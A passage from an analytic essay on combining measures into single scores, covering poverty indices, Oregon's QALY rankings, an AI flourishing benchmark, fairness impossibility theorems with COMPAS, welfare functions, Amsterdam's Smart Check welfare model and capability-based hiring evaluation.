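2. Give each indicator a weight, and add up the weights of everything that a person lacks.
3. Choose a cut-off, and count everyone whose total reaches it as poor.
4. Report the headcount, which is the share of people who are poor, and the intensity, which is the average share of the weighted goods that poor people lack. Multiply them to get an index.

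In the example, the two goods have equal weight. The results depend on whether a person counts as poor when they lack one good or only when they lack both.

| Cut-off | Town | Headcount | Intensity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks at least one | Northtown | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Lacks at least one | Southtown | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Lacks both | Northtown | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Lacks both | Southtown | 0% | None are poor | 0 |

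With the lower cut-off, the index is 0.5 in both towns, so it again hides the overlap. The headcount and the intensity show it, which is a good reason to publish them separately. With the higher cut-off, the index differs between the towns, but Southtown appears to have no poverty, even though everyone there lacks something basic.

UNDP's Multidimensional Poverty Index applies this method to ten indicators. The two for health and the two for education each have a weight of one sixth, and the six for living standards, such as electricity and sanitation, each have a weight of one eighteenth. People count as poor if the weights of the indicators on which they fall short add up to at least one third. Someone who lacks only adequate nutrition has a total of one sixth, so the index does not count them as poor. Nussbaum could not accept the index as a full account of what people are owed. Counting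 everyone with at least one shortfall would fit her theory better, but it might class most of a poor country's population as poor and give an aid agency little help in finding the worst off.

### Oregon's ranking of medical treatments

Oregon used a combined measure to make decisions about patients. In 1989, its legislature created a Health Services Commission to rank treatments for the state's public health programme. The state would pay only for treatments above a certain line on the list.

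In 1990, the commission tried ranking pairs of conditions and treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year. This unit counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as a fraction, so it combines length of life with pain, mobility and other aspects of health. Under the resulting list, tooth caps could qualify for funding when emergency surgery for appendicitis did not. The commission withdrew the list after widespread criticism.

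Invented figures show how such an order can arise. Suppose a tooth cap costs $40 and produces 0.4 units of benefit, while an appendix operation costs $5,000 and produces 40 units. The cap costs $100 per unit and the operation $125, so the cap ranks higher, although the operation benefits the patient a hundred times as much. A defender of the ranking could point out that $5,000 would pay for 125 caps, which would produce 50 units in total.

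This argument has force, but many people would still save the patient with appendicitis, who might die within days. They mainly object to adding up small benefits to many people until the total outweighs one person's life, and that objection would apply even if health were a single good. So the case supports Nussbaum less directly than it first seems to. Small errors also matter when two ratios are this close. If the operation cost $3,900 instead of $5,000, it would rank above the tooth cap.

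Under the new method, the commission's members first ranked broad categories of treatment by their importance to the individual and to society, and by how necessary they were. They then placed each pair of condition and treatment in a category and ranked the pairs within it, with cost playing only a small part. A cheap dental treatment could no longer rank above life-saving surgery just because it cost less. Oregon has since changed the categories. Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) describes a version, in use from 2008, with nine ranked categories and more emphasis on prevention and chronic disease.

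Oregon still ranked every treatment on the list and funded only those above a line, but cost per unit of benefit no longer determined the order by itself. The new method may seem no kinder to a patient whose treatment falls just below the line, but it fits Nussbaum's view that people can rank unlike goods without a common scale.

Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, urged Oregon legislators to stop the state from using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to rank services. Disability advocates have long objected that QALYs give less weight to years lived with a disability. If a year with a certain disability scores 0.7, ten extra years count as 7 QALYs for a patient with that disability and 10 for someone in full health.

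### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

In July 2025, the technology company Gloo and its partners introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a composite index that scores language models on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*). The benchmark measures the quality of a model's answers, not whether the people who read them live better lives afterward.

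Each of the seven dimensions has three component scores from 0 to 100. The objective score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model gets right. For the subjective score, other language models act as expert judges and grade written answers to questions in that dimension. The tangential score covers answers to questions from other dimensions, such as advice about savings that also affects a marriage. The score for each dimension is the geometric mean of its three components, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

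OpenAI's o3 ranked first among 28 models, with an overall score of 72. Its component scores for faith were 74, 43 and 25, which have a geometric mean of 43. Its scores on the other dimensions ranged from 66 to 88.

Hilliard and colleagues say they chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area "cannot mask weaknesses in another", but it reduces this masking only slightly. The arithmetic mean of o3's seven scores is 73, and the geometric mean is less than two points lower, despite o3's very low score for faith. A model that scored 71 in every area would have ranked below o3.

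Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) compares test results from December 2025 and June 2026. Between the two tests, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions about character fell from 83% to 37%. Its overall score fell only from 83 to 79, when the leaders among the 36 models tested in June scored 83 to 84. Each of the 21 components has an exponent of only 1/21 in the overall score, so losing more than half of one component lowers the total by about three points. A reader who saw only the overall score could not tell that one component had fallen so sharply.

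As with the HDI, equal overall scores can hide large differences. In the 2025 results, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 both score 63 overall. DeepSeek-V3 scores higher on six of the seven dimensions, but it scores 52 for character against Llama's 80. Someone choosing a model to advise teenagers might care a great deal about that difference.

The components are weighted equally, but the individual questions are not. About 268 multiple-choice questions test character and about 27 test happiness, yet each set produces one component with the same exponent. A single answer about happiness can therefore affect the total about ten times as much as one about character. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of questions reflects the available datasets rather than an ideal balance. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which proposes a "Return on Flourishing" measure for AI, leaves the question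 of how to set its weights to future work.

Some information is lost before the benchmark takes the geometric mean. The judges' grading scheme gives harmful answers negative points, but the benchmark raises every negative result to zero. A useless refusal can also score zero, so the score doesn't distinguish dangerous advice from no advice. The benchmark then takes an ordinary average across answers. If nine answers score 90 and a harmful one scores 0, the average is 81, the same as for ten fairly good answers that each score 81.

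The judges' standards matter even more than the formula. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, compared a general version of their evaluation with a Christian one. Both versions used the same questions and combined scores with a geometric mean, but the Christian judges looked for prayer, vocation, stewardship and the like. The average across 20 models was 78 on the general version and 61 on the Christian one, and o3 fell from 84 to 67. The rankings also changed. Grok 4 tied for first place on the general version but was well behind Qwen3 235B on the Christian one. Skytland and colleagues acknowledge that choices about questions, grading and aggregation build in assumptions about what is desirable. People who disagree about the good life could therefore accept the geometric mean and still reject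 every score.

It is also hard to tell whether models are improving. Between the first results and those of December 2025, o3 rose from 72 to 84 and Llama 4 Maverick from 59 to 74. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) attributes the generally higher scores to progress in the models, but these two models were already in the first test. Between the two sets of results, the researchers cut the questions from 1,229 to 807 and changed the balance between dimensions, which seems a likelier explanation for the rise. Even if the questions stay the same, the judges' ratings can change. By June 2026, the judge for faith was rating 39% of GPT OSS 120B's answers from other dimensions as relevant, up from 24%, and Gloo could not explain the increase.

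Readers can check the 2025 results because Hilliard and colleagues published every model's component scores. Skytland and colleagues published overall scores for each model and averages for each dimension, but they share the component scores only with vetted researchers who ask, to prevent developers from training models to do well on particular parts of the test. This precaution is sensible, but the public can no longer see where a model with a high overall score is weak.

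## Can fairness metrics be combined into one score?

Fairness metrics are harder to satisfy together than the components of a benchmark, which developers can often raise all at once by building a better model. When the outcome a model predicts is more common in one group than in another, no model with realistic errors can equalise all the main fairness metrics. Anyone who wants a single fairness score must therefore choose one metric or decide how much weight to give each.

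### Chouldechova's identity

Suppose a court uses a model to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. Three rates from the hiring test apply here, with a flag in place of a pass. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the model does not flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend.

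Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that any three of these four quantities determine the other:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the model correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct flag, so the total number of false alarms is *Np*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this total by *N*(1 − *p*), the number of people who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

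In an invented example, the PPV is 60% and the FNR is 30% in both groups, but the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 600 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 210 | 210 |
| Flagged, but don't reoffend | 140 | 140 |
| Don't reoffend | 300 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 140/300 = 47% | 140/700 = 20% |

The model wrongly predicts that 140 people in each group will reoffend. Group A has 300 people who don't reoffend and group B has 700, so a person who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A.

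The court could lower group A's false positive rate to 20%, but only by giving up one of the other equalities. If it kept the positive predictive value at 60%, the model would have to miss 70% of group A's reoffenders. If it kept the false negative rate at 30%, the positive predictive value in group A would have to rise to 78%, and a flag would indicate a different probability of reoffending in each group.

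### COMPAS and the impossibility theorems

This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label meant the same for both groups, because similar shares of Black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend.

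Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had described the scores correctly. The base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal across the two groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual difference was larger, mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which raises the last term in the equation.

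None of this shows that COMPAS was fair. Courts usually learn that someone has reoffended from a new arrest. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap in base rates is itself unjust, and equal predictive values would only reproduce that injustice.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. In each group, about 30% of people with a score of 30%, for example, should have the outcome. The two groups should have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and the same average score among people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come very close to meeting them only if one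 of these exceptions is nearly true.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the dispute over fairness metrics to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers studying school and employment tests found that their definitions of fairness conflicted. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can't satisfy any two of the three families of criteria: independence, separation and sufficiency. For example, if a score is accurate on average within each group, its average in each group must equal that group's base rate. Groups with base rates of 50% and 30% then have different average scores, so the score can't be independent of group membership.

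Smola and Smola's main theorem shows that if the data for two groups differ at all, a model can pass every test on a finite checklist and still fail some other test. Completing a checklist therefore doesn't prove that a model is fair, whether the measure is single-valued or multi-valued. But the theorem covers any statistical difference between groups, including ones that harm nobody. For example, two groups could have the same average income and the same error rates and differ only in how often their members move house. A list of indicators can leave that difference out without overlooking an injustice.

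### How close can a model get?

Exact equality may be unnecessary. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) ask what happens if developers accept small gaps. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%. A model with PPVs of 75% and 70% and an FNR of 30% in both groups has false positive rates of 23% and 20%, so none of the three gaps exceeds five points. Allowing five-point gaps isn't enough for groups A and B above. Even if group A's PPV and FNR each differed from group B's by the full five points, at 65% and 35%, the false positive rates would still be 35% for A and 20% for B.

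Bell and colleagues counted the mathematically possible combinations of rates and found 3,640 with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations remained when base rates differed by less than 20 points, which covers many real cases. They also looked for suitable selections in five real datasets with 16 prediction tasks. For employment in New York, where the base rates were 44% for women and 49% for men, suitable selections existed whatever share of people the model had to select. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, none existed.

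However, the absolute gap in base rates is an unreliable guide. In the Ukrainian language exam, the base rates were 11% for boys and 4% for girls, a gap of only about six points, but the search again found nothing. This is because the first term of Chouldechova's equation, p/(1 − p), is about 2.7 times as large for boys as for girls. For base rates of 50% and 40%, the ratio is only 1.5.

These results are encouraging, but the computer used the true outcomes to make its selections. Even when a suitable selection exists, it may be impossible for any model to find it from what an employer or school knows in advance.

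Other ways around the conflict have drawbacks or depend on certain conditions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) describes a method that keeps scores accurate within each group and also equalises one kind of error. It randomly selects some people in the better-served group and replaces their predictions with the group's base rate. This makes the groups more equal by basing some people's decisions on less information, and it would be hard to explain to any of them why they were selected. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that behaviour is fixed. If people respond to how a system classifies them, the base rates can change, and there are classifiers that equalise both error rates and predictive values.

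### Does conflict show that there is no common scale?

Two demands can conflict even when both are measured on the same scale. A mother who has promised £60 to each of her two children and has only £100 can't keep both promises, although both are sums of money. So the impossibility theorems don't support Nussbaum. Even if no model can satisfy every fairness metric, it doesn't follow that the metrics stand for goods that have no common scale.

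The same is true of fairness metrics. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put several of them on one scale and show that they still conflict. Their result applies to scores that are accurate on average across the whole population. For a yes-or-no outcome, a weighted sum of the gaps between groups must equal a quantity that they call the total unfairness budget:

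budget = mean squared error × difference in group membership

The budget for groups A and B can be worked out in three steps.

1. Across both groups, 60% of the people whom the model flags reoffend, and 20% of the rest do. Treat these as risk scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The average squared difference between the scores and what happened, counting reoffending as 1 and not reoffending as 0, is 0.195.
2. Group A accounts for 50% of the people who reoffend and 30% of those who don't. The difference is 0.2.
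3. The budget is 0.195 × 0.2 = 0.039.

Of this total, 0.014 comes from the gap in false positive rates. The other 0.025 comes from a gap among the people the model didn't flag, of whom 36% reoffend in group A and 14% in group B. Changing the model without making it more accurate could shift unfairness from one form to another but could not reduce the total. The standard fairness methods that Elzayn and Goldin tested on the COMPAS data tended to reduce one form and increase another. They also tended to raise the total, because they made the predictions less accurate.

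Two metrics can share a scale and still conflict, or be compatible without sharing one. If groups A and B had the same base rate, one model could equalise every metric, but a defendant's lost freedom and a victim's injury would be no easier to measure in the same unit. Whether those harms have a common scale depends on what they are, so we can't determine it from a theorem about rates.

Elzayn and Goldin's budget doesn't settle the question either. Its weights reflect how many people are in each category and how evenly the groups are mixed there, not how bad each error is. Unfairness towards one group can also cancel unfairness towards the other in the sum. Elzayn and Goldin call their mathematical identity descriptive and leave others to decide which allocation of unfairness is acceptable.

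### A rating made from gaps

Officials may still want a rating that the public can understand. In 2023, India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body, published a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. As an invented example, an auditor could rate a system by subtracting the average gap between groups, in percentage points, from 100. This is simpler than an official rating would be, but it can show what can go wrong when an auditor combines gaps.

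The hiring test from the beginning had gaps of 25 points in selection rates, 10 in false positive rates, 40 in false negative rates and 0 in positive predictive value. The average gap is 18.75, so the test gets a fairly high score of 81, even though it turns away 60% of suitable screen-reader users. The score would be the same if the groups swapped places, so a reader couldn't tell from it which group the test disadvantages.

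Suppose the employer replaces the test with a coin flip for each applicant. On average, half of each group passes, including half of the suitable people and half of the unsuitable ones. In each group, half of the people who pass are suitable. All four gaps are zero, so the coin flip scores 100.

The choice of metrics also sets hidden weights. Because half of each group is suitable, the gap in selection rates is the average of the gaps in the two error rates, (10 + 40)/2 = 25. Including the selection-rate gap in the score therefore counts the same errors twice. If it is left out, the test scores 83.

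A rating like this could still be a useful warning. If the same system's rating fell from 81 to 60 in a year, somebody should look at the separate gaps. But a high score is weak evidence of fairness, and adding more gaps to the average wouldn't stop the coin from getting the highest score.

### Welfare functions

The coin scores best because gaps don't depend on how well anyone does. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, show that the same problem can arise in training. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes their set-up as training a classifier while keeping the difference in welfare between two groups below a limit. Lowering that limit can make both groups worse off, which is levelling down again. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also identifies cases where fairness constraints make some subgroups significantly worse off.

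A welfare function avoids this mistake because it rises when someone gains and nobody loses. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) propose judging models this way in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*. They borrow Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it. In their version, a developer should imagine having an equal chance of being any person the model affects, and judge the model as someone who dislikes risk would.

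Heidari and colleagues give an example in which four models provide different benefits to five people. To score a model, they raise each person's benefit to a power between 0 and 1, so that extra benefit counts for less when someone already has a lot, and then average the results. With a power of one half, the score is the average of the square roots of the benefits.

| Model | Benefits to the five people | Average benefit | Average square root |
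|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 each | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 each | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1 | 0.996 |

When two models have the same average, the more equal one ranks higher, so A ranks above B and C above D. But D ranks above A, even though A is perfectly equal, because one person loses 0.02 under D while the other four gain at least 0.1 each. A measure of inequality alone would rank A above D. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (Liang and Lu, 2024) likewise concludes that the usual fairness metrics and the welfare approach are fundamentally different.

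Heidari and colleagues also trained models with a minimum level of welfare. Raising the minimum made the models less accurate but consistently shrank the gaps in error rates between groups.

### The power mean

Researchers often use a general formula that covers many welfare functions, called the power mean. For *n* people with well-being levels *u*₁ to *uₙ*, it is:

M = ((*u*₁ᵖ + … + *uₙ*ᵖ)/*n*)^(1/p)

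Here *p* sets how much priority the worse-off get, and no longer stands for a base rate. Suppose two groups have well-being levels of 9 and 4 under model X, and 6 each under model Y.

| *p* | Common name | X | Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average, or utilitarian welfare | 6.5 | 6 | X |
| 0.5 | | 6.25 | 6 | X |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean, or Nash welfare | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 5.54 | 6 | Y |
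| −10 | | 4.29 | 6 | Y |
| −∞ (as a limit) | Minimum, or egalitarian welfare | 4 | 6 | Y |

As *p* falls, the result moves from the average towards the lowest level. When *p* is −10, for example, 4⁻¹⁰ is more than 3,000 times as large as 9⁻¹⁰, so the worse-off group almost completely determines the result.

*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that the average is the same whether half the people are at 1 and half at 0 or everyone is at 0.5. The geometric mean and the minimum differ between these two cases, but both fall to zero if a single person is at zero, whatever happens to everyone else.

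Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, shows that the power mean follows from seven conditions:

1. If someone gains and nobody loses, the score rises.
2. It doesn't matter which person has which level.
3. Tiny changes in well-being don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
4. People who do equally well under two options don't affect how the options rank.
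5. Multiplying everyone's level by the same number doesn't change the ranking.
6. Doubling everyone's level doubles the score, and likewise for other multiples.
7. If everyone is at 1, the score is 1.

The first five conditions leave only functions that rank options the same way as some power mean. The last two determine the score itself. If we also require that making levels more equal without changing their average never lowers the score, *p* can't be above 1. The minimum is a limiting case that breaks the strict form of condition 1, since raising model X's better-off group from 9 to 10 leaves the minimum at 4.

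Cousins also defines a version for harms, called malfare, because machine learning usually starts from losses and there is no neutral way to turn a loss into a benefit. Malfare uses values of *p* of at least 1 and gives more weight to larger losses as *p* increases. As *p* approaches infinity, malfare approaches the loss of the worst-off group, which Hashimoto and colleagues tried to minimise.

This is the best case for one score. A city comparing forty models would get a complete ranking and would never choose a model that is worse for everyone than another option. It would also have to publish one number, *p*, for how much priority it gives the worse-off, which citizens could debate. None of these advantages depends on treating fairness as a gap, and a dashboard alone provides none of them.

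### One number for each person

But every power mean starts with one number for each person or group. In *Optimal Voting* (2026), for example, that number is the utility each voter would get from a candidate. *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (2026) adds that these numbers must be comparable across populations and above zero. The formula doesn't provide a way to produce inputs that meet these requirements.

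Heidari and colleagues calculate their inputs with an assumed benefit function, which compares what a model predicts for someone with what that person deserves. One version is the prediction minus the true outcome, plus one. In the hiring test, with a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, a suitable applicant gets 1 for passing and 0 for failing, while an unsuitable applicant gets 2 for passing and 1 for failing. The average is 1.00 for sighted applicants and 0.75 for screen-reader users, so the function reflects that the test serves one group worse. But a suitable blind applicant who passes after struggling with unlabelled buttons for two hours gets 1, the same as a suitable sighted applicant who passes in twenty minutes.

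A developer could add goods such as access, privacy and health to the benefit function. Nussbaum disputes this step because the developer would have to decide how much of one good makes up for a lack of another. Later choosing a welfare function that strongly protects the worst-off person doesn't undo that decision. Suppose Leila scores 9 for health and 1 for political voice, and Tom scores 5 for each. If the analyst averages the two goods, both have a well-being of 5. The minimum across people is then also 5, and the score doesn't show that Leila has almost no political voice.

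Some of Cousins's conditions are much less plausible when the analyst also uses them to combine goods within one life. Condition 2 makes sense for people because people matter equally. Applied to goods, it would mean that 9 for health and 1 for political voice is exactly as good as the reverse, and nobody has a reason to believe that. Giving goods different weights would avoid this result, but someone would have to choose the weights. Condition 4 also looks doubtful, because whether a year of schooling is worth more than some extra income may depend on whether the person is starving, even if she is equally hungry under both options.

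A defender of welfare functions can reply that people do judge how well someone's life is going overall, and that a rough number is enough. This reply is reasonable when the goods rise and fall together, but it is weakest in the cases that concern Nussbaum, where one good is very low and the others are high.

She could still accept one power mean for everyone's health and another for everyone's political voice, since neither combines goods.

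### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and target them better. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and an investigation can delay payments. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

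Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could have learned any bias caseworkers had shown.

The city gave journalists the code and ran tests for them on the data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes these results for the original model.

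| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three metrics and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as worth investigating. Because these rates differ, Chouldechova's equation rules out equality on all the metrics at once.

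Amsterdam sensibly wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the false positive share. This metric divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the number of all applicants, including those who did need investigating. Suppose a city wrongly flags 10 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, giving both a false positive share of 10%. If 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second needed no investigation, their risks of being wrongly flagged are 12.5% and 25%.

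When the city tested the model on recent applications, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the opposite among cases that had not needed it. After this change, the model wrongly flagged nearly the same share of Western and non-Western applicants.

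Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened other gaps, including the one between the false discovery rates of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting made this worse. Lighthouse Reports compares the process to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one bias always increases another. That describes what happened in Amsterdam, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

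In 2023, Amsterdam tried the reweighted Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 real welfare applications. The bias had reversed, so that the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

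*Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the government's public Algorithm Register, now lists the model as out of use but still includes the city's earlier statement that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

A combined score would probably not have saved the project. The reweighted model looked fair on the chosen metric before the pilot and then failed on new applications, which can happen however many metrics are used. Counting errors was still clearly useful, because it showed that ending the pilot meant returning to a biased process. When the city tested its caseworkers in the same way, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

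The four metrics in the table did not measure all of the harm. Each compares groups, so each would be equal across groups even if the city wrongly investigated half the people in every group. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, calls harms like this noncomparative, because they leave people badly off by some standard and not just worse off than others. Michelson's main example is pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high for all customers. Michelson argues that developers should first list the harms a system could cause and then tie each metric to one of them.

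Before the pilot began, Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, had objected to a harm that doesn't depend on comparing groups. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age, but in March 2022 they still asked the city to abandon the experiment. They wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on every applicant was "disproportionate". Equalizing false positive shares between groups would not have answered that objection.

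## Can numbers and people's testimony be used in one measure?

Researchers use mixed measures, which report testimony alongside numbers, for harms that a count records poorly. If an employer turns down two applicants, one politely and the other in a way that humiliates her, a count of rejections records both the same way. Amsterdam's Participation Council stated its objection to Smart Check in words, and the city could not have learned the same thing from an error rate.

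People may mind harms that are hard to count more than those that are easy to count. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, cite research in which people in severe poverty named powerlessness, shame and humiliation, rather than physical pain, as their chief concerns. They warn that anyone looking for something to measure will be tempted to choose income or the spread of a disease instead.

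In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 job seekers between June and September 2024. One found automated screening "very dystopian" because passing a series of automated gates seemed unrelated to the job. Another met barriers on application forms and wondered what obstacles the job itself would bring. The employer's false negative rate does not count applicants who give up for that reason.

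Testimony is weaker evidence about how software works. Several of the job seekers believed that employers' systems rejected people for missing keywords, and some filled their applications with words from the job advert. Only the employers' records could show whether they were right, but without the interviews an auditor might not have known to ask for those records.

### Five steps for a hiring test

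Lundgard adapts a procedure for building such a measure from the philosopher Colleen Murphy and the engineer Paolo Gardoni. The example below applies it to an employer whose online test has to work with screen readers. The third capability and all the numbers are invented.

1. The people affected choose the capabilities that matter. Lundgard suggests two for a hiring platform, completing the test and being able to contact a human recruiter. Suppose a panel of applicants adds a third, respectful treatment.
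2. They choose indicators for each capability. The panel picks the share of screen-reader users who finish without reporting difficulties, the share of requests for help that a person answers within a day, and a rating for respect from 1 to 5 with a written comment.
3. If they wish, they rescale each indicator to run from 0 to 1. A share of 70% becomes 0.7. For a rating, they subtract 1 and divide by 4, so an average of 2.2 becomes 0.3. The comments can stay as text.
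4. They combine the results, for example by averaging them.
5. The developers redesign the test until everyone affected reaches a minimum level. They then raise the minimum and continue.

The second step is harder than it looks. Lundgard notes that screen readers can slow people down when they navigate a website and make them much faster than sighted people when they read text. If an employer measured only the total time each applicant takes, a blind applicant could lose ten minutes to unlabelled buttons, make up that time on the reading passages and finish in a normal time. Someone who uses a screen reader every day would probably know to measure the two parts separately.

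### What happens when the employer takes an average

Suppose the employer tries two designs with screen-reader users. Under design A, everyone finishes, but monitoring software watches them through a webcam and keeps warning blind applicants to look at the screen. Design B has no webcam but is clumsier to use.

| Capability | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the test | 1.0 | 0.7 |
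| Contacting a person | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Respectful treatment | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The averages are equal, although most people would want to know about the webcam before choosing. By averaging, the employer has also accepted that ten more applicants in every hundred finishing the test makes up for a fall of 0.4 points in the rating for respect. Nobody on the panel agreed to this trade-off, and it is the kind that the capability approach is supposed to rule out.

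Lundgard defends averaging in a footnote. An average of several indicators can't be reduced to any one of them, the argument goes, because each is only one of many equally important indicators. None of them therefore becomes the main test of whether the system is fair. The method of combining them should not strongly favour any one quantity, and an unweighted average is the most basic way to do it. (The sentence in the footnote is missing its "not", but the argument requires one.)

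This answers the worry that the completion rate will crowd out everything else, but not Nussbaum's objection, because equal weights let one good make up for another as readily as unequal ones do. The defence also depends on the indicators being equally important, which the panel might well deny.

The fifth step works without an average. If the employer sets a threshold of 0.5 for each capability, design A fails because it scores 0.3 for respect, and design B passes. If the employer applies the threshold to the averages instead, both designs pass. Lundgard doesn't say which the procedure requires, but only a threshold for each capability protects applicants from a design that scores well on everything except respect.

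Even the first version is too lenient if it uses group results. Lundgard wants all affected parties to reach the minimum, but design B's 0.7 for completing the test means that 30 in every 100 screen-reader users ran into difficulties or never finished. The group's score does not describe the opportunity of someone who got stuck on the first page. An employer who took the fifth step literally would have to reject both designs and keep working.

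If the employer keeps raising one threshold for every capability, it ends up ranking designs by a single number, their lowest score, because that is the highest threshold a design can meet on every capability. The lowest score is 0.3 for design A and 0.7 for design B. This ranking also treats 0.7 for respect as equal to 0.7 for completion. The panel could avoid this by setting separate thresholds, perhaps 0.95 for completing the test and 0.6 for respect.

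### Who chooses the capabilities?

The result depends heavily on the first step, since design A would have won easily if nobody had mentioned respect. Capability theorists disagree about who should choose the capabilities. Lundgard reports that Sen leaves the choice to democratic discussion among the people affected, while Nussbaum offers her list of ten for each place to fill in. Anderson proposes the capabilities people need to function as equal citizens in a democracy. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns proposes selection criteria that researchers and officials can adapt to a project's size and purpose.

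For the hiring test, Sen's answer is useful because screen-reader users know things the developers don't. But a panel that spends its meetings on unlabelled buttons could overlook what happens after the test, and Nussbaum's list would help here. Lundgard points out that a person who doesn't know why she was rejected can't easily plan her next application, which restricts what Nussbaum calls practical reason. If she can't contest the decision, she also has less control over her environment. Under Anderson's standard, access to work would presumably matter more than whether the test is pleasant. Robeyns's criteria would suit an employer that has to choose a test this year and can't wait for everyone to agree.

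These answers are easier to combine than the debate between them suggests. The employer could give the panel Nussbaum's list as a set of reminders and let its members add or remove items. It is harder to decide what to do if the panel removes practical reason, which Nussbaum would insist on keeping. Sen would have to accept the panel's decision, at least if the discussion had been open and fair.

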